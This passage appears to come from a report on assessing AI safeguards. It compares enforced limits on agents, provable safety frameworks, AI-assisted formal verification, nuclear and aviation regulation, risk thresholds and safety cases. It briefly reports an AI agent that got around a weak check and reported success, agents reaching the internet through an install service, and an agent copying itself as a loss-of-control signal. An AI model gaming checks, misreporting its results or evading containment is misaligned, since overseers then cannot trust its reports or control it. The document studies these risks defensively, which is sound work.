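The most obvious drawback of fixed limits is that they make a system less useful. In the banking part of AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents under attack, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL was half as useful with its policy checks on. But the loss depends on the design. Their own agent, with its protections always on, was about as useful as CaMeL without the checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

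Bhattarai and Vu's targets for a practical system are to block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and to reduce the success rate on tasks by less than 10%. Tether's results are close to the first target. But at a 5% rate, a team that starts 20 runs a day would still have one wrongly blocked each day on average, and might soon ask for looser rules.

This pressure to widen permissions may be the greatest long-term weakness of enforced limits. The repository agent would be more useful if it could run tests, so the company lets it run programs. The tests need outside software, so the company connects it to an installation service. Each change is reasonable, but the first already breaks the original property, because a program the agent wrote could open files outside the repository. The second may also let the agent reach the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through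 a service that was there to let them install software.

*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a design called Progent, which prevents an attack from silently expanding the set of actions an agent can take. It can't stop the owner from expanding that set on purpose, so an assessor should require a new proof, or at least a new review, whenever someone adds an action or a connection.

Bhattarai and Vu respond to complaints about restrictiveness by arguing that every useful system limits its agent somehow, and that a written list at least makes the limits explicit. This helps because an assessor can read the list and object to an entry. But an explicit rule can still be wrong, as the empty list of tool calls shows.

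### Why narrow proofs are still useful

Even a narrow proof rules out a whole class of failures, however often agents try to cause them. If agents make 10,000 attempts to reach the payroll folder, a monitor that misses 1% of attempts would let about 100 through. An enforced limit would stop all 10,000 if its assumptions hold. If the chance that those assumptions are false is 1 in 1,000, the chance that even one attempt succeeds is at most 1 in 1,000.

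That figure may rise as models improve, because they would be better at finding a flaw in the operating system or persuading an employee to help. Moon and Varshney say that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of actions that pass through the verified interface, since the proof covers all of them, but not of a deployed system as a whole.

Still, the assumptions mostly concern ordinary software, which people can inspect, test and repair. If engineers fix a flaw in how the checker reads paths, the fix holds for every model that uses the checker. Retraining a model to refuse a certain request does not ensure that it will refuse the same request when worded differently.

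An assessor can use a narrow proof to shorten the list of scenarios. For the repository agent, the assessor can replace every scenario in which the agent itself sends data over the internet with one in which an assumption of the proof fails. That leaves more time to test for harms that can arise through permitted actions, which include some of the worst. For example, a chat service has to let its model answer users, so a list of permitted actions would not stop the model from giving a workable protocol for a pathogen in an answer.

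## Proving that an AI system's effects are safe

To rule out harm from permitted actions, such as a chatbot's answers, a developer would have to prove something about what happens in the world after the AI system acts.

### Why only proof might withstand a stronger adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro worry about AI systems that can outthink the people defending against them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

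1. An AI system more capable than its designers will probably find any weakness in a safeguard.
2. Testing shows only that the safeguard withstood the attacks that testers tried, and a more capable attacker will try others.
3. No amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
4. People can check a proof cheaply on simple, reliable hardware, even if they distrust the system that produced it.
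5. Anyone who wants to be sure of controlling such a system therefore needs a proof.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct, no matter who suggested it. In the same way, an untrustworthy AI system could supply a valid proof.

The argument gives a reason not to be confident in a system that nobody has proved secure when the attacker is far more capable than the testers. It does not show that every unproved system has a weakness, because a system can be secure without a proof.

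Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, puts the idea into practice. A program arrives with a proof that running it will meet a stated specification. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce this rule. They define provably compliant hardware as a device that provably meets a specification. Examples are a lock that opens only with the correct key and a graphics processor (the type of chip that runs most AI models) that runs only programs that come with a valid proof. They also describe "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks formal conditions before a machine acts. Other contracts control who may change those conditions, for example by a vote.

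In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it by drone. With provably compliant equipment, the plan could fail at several points. Data-centre chips would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off without one.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so most of the programs that carry proofs would be ordinary code. AI would discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

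Some specifications are easy to write, such as one that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a system can meet a simple specification and still be unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro say that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock proven to open only for the right code would have met its specification but given almost no protection.

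The plan also depends on nearly everyone using compliant hardware. A group with ordinary chips and its own copy of a capable model would be outside the system. In his online reply to Dickson, Omohundro accepts that his final designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the risk will be highest before that infrastructure exists.

### World model, specification and verifier

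Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

| Component | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The current situation and an output from the AI system | A description of what could happen next, including the uncertainty |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events | A judgement on whether it is acceptable |
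| Verifier | The AI system or its proposed action, the world model and the specification | A proof, a limit on the probability of a violation, or no guarantee |

Suppose an AI system controls the heater on a tank of chemicals and decides once a minute whether to switch it on. The specification is that the tank must never exceed 90 °C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees per minute with the heater on and does not rise with it off. A gatekeeper, which is a simple program between the AI system and the heater, allows heating only when the tank is at 87 °C or below.

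The verifier can prove that this arrangement meets the specification if the tank starts at 90 °C or below:

- At 87 °C or below, a minute of heating takes the tank to 90 °C at most.
- Above 87 °C, the heater stays off and the temperature does not rise.

In both cases the tank is still at 90 °C or below a minute later, so by induction it never exceeds the limit. Like the proof for the repository agent, this one holds however the AI system behaves. But the tank is outside the computer, so the proof also relies on the heating rate in the world model.

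This guarantee is deterministic. Now suppose the world model claims only that in each minute there is at most a 1 in 10 million chance of a rise above 3 degrees. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the probability of exceeding the limit on a given day is at most:

1,440 / 10,000,000 = 0.000144, or about 1 in 7,000

Dalrymple and colleagues accept both kinds of guarantee. When neither is available, they also accept an estimated upper limit that becomes reliable with more computation but could be too low at any given moment. An assessor told that a system is "guaranteed safe" should therefore ask which kind of guarantee it has.

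World models also vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them as follows:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned model that people can test against scientific ones |
| 3 | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is faithful to the laws of physics |
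| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to write the model or learn it from data. One system can also combine a strong model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it.

Specifications range from rules for a single property, such as a tank's temperature, to a description of everything people might want. Even a rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice is hard to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to identify its beliefs.

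### How the world model limits the guarantee

A guarantee about the world can be no more reliable than the world model behind it. Let *e* be the highest probability of harm when the model is right, and *d* the probability that the model is wrong. Then:

P(harm) = P(harm, given a right model) × P(right model) + P(harm, given a wrong model) × P(wrong model)

The first term is at most *e* × 1. Nothing is known about the probability of harm when the model is wrong, so it could be as high as 1, and the second term is at most 1 × *d*. Therefore:

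P(harm) ≤ e + d

If *e* is one in a million and *d* is 1%, the limit is 1.0001%. Improving the proof until *e* is one in a billion would leave the limit at about 1%, while halving *d* would almost halve it. A deterministic proof makes *e* zero, which still leaves the limit at *d*.

This is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower. If only 1 in 100 of the model's errors led to harm, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000. But an attacker would look for the errors that lead to harm, so an assessor should be slow to assume that most errors are harmless.

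For the tank, *d* includes the chance that someone pours in hot liquid or that the thermometer reads too low. It can also grow with time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of failure at each step, *ε*, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Supporters of the framework therefore suggest letting an AI system run for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

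The evidence that *d* is small has to come from observation. An engineer can compare the model's predictions with what happens, but the 3/*n* limit from tests of safeguards applies too. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 independent comparisons without an error. A proof about effects in the world has the same weakness as a probabilistic safeguard, except that the engineer has to test a model of the surroundings instead of an AI system's behaviour.

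One way to reduce *d* is to make the model more cautious. Suppose the tank's model allows for a rise of up to 10 degrees a minute, so the gatekeeper permits heating only at 80 °C or below. The proof now also covers some electrical faults. But if the real rise is never more than 3 degrees, the heater can't take the tank above 83 °C, and a process that needs 85 °C can't run. Logicians call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything that can happen and some things that can't. The more it includes, the fewer useful actions anyone can prove safe.

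Supporters would also compare the model with events while the system runs. If the tank warmed by 5 degrees in a minute, a monitor would detect the model's error and switch control to a simpler backup. A monitor that caught 90% of such errors in time would lower the limit from about 1% to about 0.1%. However, that monitor is itself a reactive, probabilistic safeguard, and it has to act before the harm becomes irreversible.

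### Can proofs reach the physical world?

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate his objection that proofs apply only to systems of symbols. Engineers had used formal verification to check that certain internal errors would not make the rover's software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

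Omohundro answers that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens under ordinary conditions on Earth, and that engineers have reliable design rules based on physics. Other participants in the discussion dispute how much that theory can predict about everyday objects, because the calculations are far too long for any computer.

Omohundro replies that a proof does not always require the full calculation. Take a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with no friction, where *x* is the weight's distance from its resting point and *v* is its speed. The total energy never changes:

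E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Since ½mv² can't be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2E/k). This limit holds for all time, and nobody had to simulate the motion.

His reply works for systems that engineers design to be simple enough to verify, such as the spring or the tank. It works less well for people and advanced AI systems, which have no known equation of this kind. Omohundro agrees that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail and would instead put provable constraints on them. Such constraints help with an AI system behind a gatekeeper, but not with the people who read what it writes.

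### The problem of biology and society

Biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to prove that an AI system's effects are safe. Dickson illustrates how far off such a proof is with a 2022 simulation of a single very simple cell, which covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do all its damage. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people is harder still, because anyone might repeat the answer anywhere, and people disagree about what counts as misleading. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA safe for humans is far beyond current science, since biologists don't know what much of human genetic material does.

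Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to approve a list of DNA sequences and for the synthesiser to provably make nothing else. They never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. This answers the objection well, but it claims less than their paper does, where design software produces only what is provably safe for humans. The proof would show only that the synthesiser keeps to the list, which is close to a fixed limit on its actions. People would still have to judge whether the sequences on the list are safe.

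Supporters of the framework also suggest testing whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, which requires much less biology than simulating a whole illness. If none could, the virus could not infect people. The test would be deliberately too strict, so it would block some useful gene therapies. It also leaves out other harms, such as crop diseases, and nobody has built such a system.

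Supporters of the framework largely concede that it does not suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to formally specify what is safe. They recommend it for things like electricity grids and supply chains. The framework would therefore not cover a chatbot that gives a user a workable protocol for making a pathogen.

### Incomplete data and unfamiliar machines

Even with a perfect set of rules, we can't predict anything without knowing the initial conditions. Dickson notes that researchers at Google needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and that the map took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

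Supporters reply that a proof can use ranges instead of exact measurements. For the tank, the gatekeeper only has to check whether the temperature is above 87 °C, not where every molecule is. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle human behavior similarly, by listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case.

When people are only part of the background, a verifier can check every action they might take, such as every button an operator could press on a tank's control panel. This method doesn't work when the danger is the AI system's influence on what people do. If the model allows a reader to respond to a message in any way, including by attacking someone, then no message is provably safe. A useful proof would need a model that excludes some reactions, and good evidence that those reactions won't occur.

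Dickson objects that checking a proof is not enough to establish that a physical machine is safe. A mathematician can check a proof on paper without trusting anyone, but someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof of safety also needs to know that the machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. People who use a chatbot over the internet are in a worse position because they cannot inspect the machine at all.

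Supporters answer that a cryptographic signature can tie a proof to a particular system and reveal later changes, though they accept that this requires hardware nobody has tampered with. The difficulty remains in 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for a British research programme, lists it among the open problems. She notes that a regulator or another company needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question.

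### Is a world model worth the effort?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the difficulty of showing that an AI system is safe, because developers must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these assumptions are at least written down where others can inspect them. They add that the AI systems they fear most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. They argue that if such systems can predict the world well enough to do that, people should be able to build accurate world models too.

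The second reply is weak because a defender's model has to cover every plan an attacker might choose, while the attacker only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan to succeed. The most accurate model might also exist only inside an AI system that nobody trusts.

The reply about assumptions is stronger, although a threat model can also state its assumptions openly. Unlike a threat model, a formal model lets a computer check every case it covers, including combinations that no analyst would think to examine. Whether this is worth the work depends on the subject. The tank's model is two sentences long, but a model of everything that might follow from a chatbot's answers may be impossible to write, and an assessor would learn more from the scenarios and tests that Hatfield-Dodds prefers.

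Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can usefully verify the billions of numbers in a large AI model. This is true, but it does not count against the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which can check what the AI system proposes to do without explaining how it decided. Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about replacing general AI with narrower, verified software are harder to answer. He expects such software would often perform worse than machine learning, and that a user could add a simple loop to turn a system that only gives advice into one that acts.

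### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but would come too late to help much with models of the world. There is now evidence on the first prediction.

Before recent advances in AI, people had to write most formal proofs about software by hand. The best-known example is the verification of seL4, a kernel, which is the small central program of an operating system. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the kernel has 8,700 lines of code and its main proofs have about 165,000, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. After the team added one feature, re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. The length of a proof also seems to grow with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so doubling the statement's length would make the proof about four times as long.

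The effort did produce strong software. In HACMS, an American defence research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

AI agents have since taken over much of the writing. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, where a solver fills in much of the proof automatically. On a simpler task in Dafny, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% within a year. These figures date from September 2025, so current models may do better.

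Existing software can be harder to verify. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) compares automated systems for Coq, another proof language. It lists success rates of 48% and 33% for two systems from 2026, which were tested on different numbers of theorems from the same collection.

Complete projects have also become much cheaper. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that two researchers used AI agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The agents worked for 2,153 hours and produced 235 million tokens (fragments of text). The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also rented some computers. These expenses exclude their own time, which must have been substantial, since the transcripts contain 6,058 prompts. xv6 and seL4 are different programs with different proofs, so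 comparing the two projects does not measure the saving exactly.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) does give an estimate. In this project, AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security programs, and the cost of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. But some defects survived the proofs:

- One encoder was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support.
- A program that derived encryption keys put values in the wrong order and still passed every check.
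- An AI agent got around a weak check and reported success.

At least one of these proofs was correct but did not cover the property that mattered, because nobody had specified it. The *e* + *d* limit therefore needs another term for the probability that the specification omits a harm. Making proofs easier to produce does not reduce this term, and might increase it if people approve specifications faster than they can read them.

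*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents submitted a verified chip design for manufacture after a few weeks of evenings and weekends. It concludes that verification now makes AI-assisted engineering more productive instead of slowing it down. This is an enthusiast's account of a single project, but it too distinguishes the effort of producing proofs, which AI has changed, from the effort of trusting them, which AI alone has not.

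These results fit Dickson's prediction about proofs. They do not yet test his claim about world models, because all the projects concern software, chips or mathematics, where the rules are already known. Supporters expect AI assistants to help experts model physical systems as well. That seems plausible for an electricity grid, whose behaviour engineers understand, but AI can't supply a set of rules for society that nobody has discovered.

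### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

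In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive anyway. The programme moved £18 million from this work to its open-source tools for modelling and proof.

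It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although existing projects will continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, attributes the change to rapid progress, which it says falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper can protect only the equipment it controls, so it can't restrain a model that anyone can download and run elsewhere.

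Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Her May 2026 plan is to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Groups of AI agents would build and verify important programs, and people would inspect the specifications and assumptions. In 2025, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems as a possible demonstration. Energy networks, supply chains and medical devices may follow. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

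The stated reasons for the new direction are the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change does not show that the original framework was wrong. But the plan is now close to Omohundro's narrower aim of securing infrastructure against AI attacks. A verified firewall could make such an attack fail, which would be valuable, but it would not prove that the AI system's other effects are safe.

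### What scientists consider feasible

Even prominent supporters of guaranteed safe AI have put their names to a cautious view of what is possible now, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026). This second Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who all helped write the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

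According to the document, current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. It describes quantitative verification as neither common nor practical for these systems, but supports more research. The directions it recommends include proofs about AI-written code, the software around an AI model, and containment measures. It also lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their surroundings, and methods for turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code.

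The 2025 Singapore Consensus divided safety research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention alone was not enough.

Some of the recommended proofs already exist on a small scale, including Moon and Varshney's verified agent framework. If a developer claims to have proved that a frontier model's effects on the world are safe, an assessor should first ask to see the world model and the evidence that it is accurate.

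## Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model's effects on the world are safe, so an assessor has to judge the safeguards from test results, estimates, rehearsals and narrow proofs. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and submarines have worked with similar mixtures of evidence for decades, and they give some kinds more weight than others.

### How nuclear regulators decide

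American nuclear regulators start with a fixed list of accidents that a reactor must survive, however unlikely they are. For example, according to lecture notes from a university's Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering, the emergency cooling system must cope with a complete break of the largest coolant pipe while the plant has no outside electricity and one active part of the cooling system has failed in the worst possible place.

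Engineers calculate what would happen next, including the highest temperature of the fuel's metal casing and the radiation dose to a person at the edge of the site. The plant passes if every result is within the limits set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nobody has to calculate exactly how often such an accident would occur, although the limits are stricter for more frequent kinds of accident.

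The NRC also uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to assess risks beyond the list. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, describes a 1995 policy under which PRA supplements the fixed tests. PRA estimates how often each accident would damage the reactor's core and shows which accidents deserve attention first.

Regulators trust neither method completely, so they also require several layers of protection, called defence in depth. In a reactor, the fuel pellets, their metal casing, the coolant pipes and the containment building each hold back radioactive material. The NRC says these layers are meant to account for uncertainty. The *Defense in depth* section of the American regulations bars a plant's safety analysis from relying on a single design feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust". An assessor who applied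 this rule to AI would want a second barrier behind even a limit that has been proven, in case the proof rests on a false assumption.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Probabilistic analysis had a difficult start. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited the engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser, liked the method but wondered whether the commission dared attempt the study yet.

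The NRC, which had taken over regulation, published the result in 1975. Its press release said that a person living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. Critics objected, and the NRC asked an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

The reviewers praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They believed the study greatly understated its uncertainty, because data were scarce, some of the statistics were questionable, and nobody had been able to quantify common-cause failures. They also found the summary made reactors look safer than the study justified.

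In January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable (NRC, 1979). It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and either quantified the uncertainty or made cautious assumptions.

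Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Small coolant leaks and operator error both contributed to the accident, and NRC historian Thomas Wellock points out in *The Reactor Safety Study* that the 1975 study had identified both as important causes of meltdowns. Official investigations then called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing reviews, new designs and inspection priorities.

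The accident showed that analysts can identify important causes of accidents even when they can't estimate the total risk reliably, though one accident could not show that the study's overall number was right. Murray and colleagues may be in a similar position with their cyber models, since they trust the comparisons more than the exact figures.

Wellock also attributes part of the method's recovery to a change of purpose. Analysts no longer had to show that reactors were safer than other technologies, so they could look for ways to make reactors safer. An AI developer that estimates the risk of its own product is under pressure to show that the product is safe, as the reactor analysts once were, because it wants to release it.

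### Aircraft, submarines and banks

An aircraft manufacturer must show that its aircraft can still climb safely after an engine fails at the most critical point of takeoff. Touzet and colleagues explain that an aircraft must pass this test even though such a failure is unlikely. But passing a list of tests does not prevent accidents that arise from interactions between crews, procedures and equipment, so from the late 1990s regulators also required the industry to look for hazards and assess their likelihood and severity.

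The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme relies much less on probability. It aims to ensure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. However skilled the people who did the work, the Navy will not certify a submarine without "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that someone can verify from observations, measurements or tests. An inspector might check the records for a batch of steel or the result of a pressure test. The programme does not certify submarines on probability estimates because nobody can verify them in this way.

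SUBSAFE also makes separate groups responsible for design, materials, and construction and testing, so that each group's evidence can be checked independently. Submarine engineers still use probability to study unfamiliar hazards, such as fires in new lithium-ion batteries.

| Industry | Fixed requirement | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Survive listed accidents under pessimistic assumptions | Find and rank other accidents |
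| Aviation | Climb safely after an engine failure at the worst moment of takeoff | Assess the likelihood of a wide range of hazards |
| Submarines | Provide verified evidence about the hull and recovery from flooding | Study new hazards, but not certify |
| Banking | Survive set crises, such as a severe recession | Estimate losses and keep them within limits |
| Cybersecurity | None that applies generally | Estimate losses in money |

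### Should AI combine both methods?

Touzet and colleagues base their case for combining both methods in AI on these five industries, but some support it better than others. Their main evidence of a deterministic element in cybersecurity is that analysts score the severity of software flaws without considering their likelihood, and a severity score doesn't guarantee anything. A bank that passes a stress test has shown only that it could survive one imagined crisis. The nuclear, aviation and submarine examples are more relevant because in each, someone must demonstrate a specific property before the system may operate.

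Industries' use of both methods also doesn't prove that the combination made them safe, because they have had decades of experience and can learn from accidents that are usually limited in scale. But there is a good argument for the combination that doesn't depend on their record. Fixed tests cover only listed events, and probabilistic estimates can be badly wrong for rare events, so each method compensates for a weakness in the other.

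The main difficulty is that developers can't yet produce much deterministic evidence about opaque models. Reactor designers can use the laws of physics to predict what happens when a pipe breaks, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting a model's answers. Touzet and colleagues add that a model may find ways around even a well-defined rule. If regulators required a proof about the model itself today, they would in effect ban it.

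For now, the deterministic evidence has to come from the ordinary software around the model, so it can't support a claim that a chatbot will never give dangerous advice.

Without understanding the model, assessors can also follow the nuclear practice of assuming that one part has already failed. With all three safeguards working independently, the programming assistant was expected to lead to 0.0005 serious attacks a year. If the classifier stopped working, that would rise to 0.01. If staff also depended on the classifier's alerts to notice misuse, it would rise to 0.05, a hundred times the original estimate. A regulator could require the developer to keep expected attacks below a set limit even with one safeguard failed, however unlikely the developer thinks that failure is.

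### Setting a risk threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act | Computing power is a poor guide to risk |
| Capability | The model can carry out a certain type of cyberattack in a test | The result does not show how much harm would follow |
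| Risk | The model raises the yearly chance of a given harm by more than a set amount | Estimates of the risk are unreliable |

They recommend starting with a risk threshold, then using a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the system over it and which safeguards would bring it back under. The developer can then test for those capabilities, which is easier than estimating the risk afresh for every decision. Deriving the capability threshold from the risk threshold also gives it a justification it would otherwise lack.

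Other industries publish numerical thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. UK nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They need to use judgement for plants between the two figures.

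AI companies now mostly choose their own limits. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, call the choice of limits a political question that governments have left to the companies. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to answer it. This seems right, because most people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in a company's decisions. Regulators would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

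Koessler and colleagues would let a risk threshold inform a decision but not determine it. They argue that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict rule, and that a threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A strict rule would strengthen that incentive because the whole decision would depend on one number.

But a company can easily ignore a threshold that only informs its decision. One argument for thresholds is that they stop people from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing the results, which a company can still do if it is free to override its threshold. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying what must happen when the threshold is exceeded, while leaving the final decision open. For example, the developer might have to delay the release until someone outside the company has accepted its written reasons for going ahead.

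For some harms, any numerical estimate would have an enormous range, so Caputo and colleagues suggest using scenarios to define risk tiers instead. The full scenario defines the highest tier, and partial signs of it define lower ones. For loss of control, a lower tier might begin when an agent copies itself to another computer during a test. The developer would decide in advance what to do at each tier and classify the system repeatedly, from before training until after release.

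### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A developer can bring its estimates, tests and proofs together in a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide one into four parts, which for the programming assistant might be:

- **Scope:** one version of the assistant, with a stated set of tools and users, for one year.
- **Objectives:** the assistant adds no more than a set number of serious attacks a year.
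- **Arguments:** the reasons why the safeguards keep the risk below that number.
- **Evidence:** the test results, estimates and proofs behind each reason.

The reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The case must reach a conclusion about outcomes, so a list of good practices is not enough. An independent reviewer checks the case before the company's board or a regulator uses it. Safety cases became popular after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough.

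Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective that shows how demanding a safety case could be. The system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose only one serious attempt a year is expected, and an attacker who gets help from the system has a 1% chance of succeeding. To meet the objective, the safeguards must fail no more than once in 100,000 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. At two weeks per trial, that is about 11,500 years of work.

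They avoid this problem in their sketch by arguing that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm. That argument no longer holds once a model has the dangerous capability, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment on separately written programs, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Touzet and colleagues, who report her criticism, add that people writing safety cases often replace a claim they can't test with a similar one they can. For example, "novices will need 60 days" might become "our red team needed 60 days". A persuasive argument can also distract readers from scenarios that nobody examined.

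Barrett and colleagues suggest involving people from outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws in the argument. Leveson similarly advises trying to show that the system is unsafe. These outsiders should be more effective if they have enough time, information and freedom to investigate the problems they find. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days, and their scope excluded assessing how well the safeguards worked.

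Supporters also point to experience in other industries, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but this is weak support because someone prone to confirmation bias when writing a safety case may be just as prone to it when judging the method.

Outside challengers could still miss a scenario that the safety case omits, so a developer needs to search for hazards separately. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues see risk models as an input to safety cases. An assessor should ask for the full list of scenarios, including the ones the developer rejected.

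### How AI companies decide now

A safety case covers one system, whereas a frontier safety framework sets out a company's general rules for assessing and responding to catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

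A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. This suggests that much of the shortfall does not come from unsolved technical problems, particularly in governance:

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

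Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most also scored close to zero for looking for previously unknown risks.

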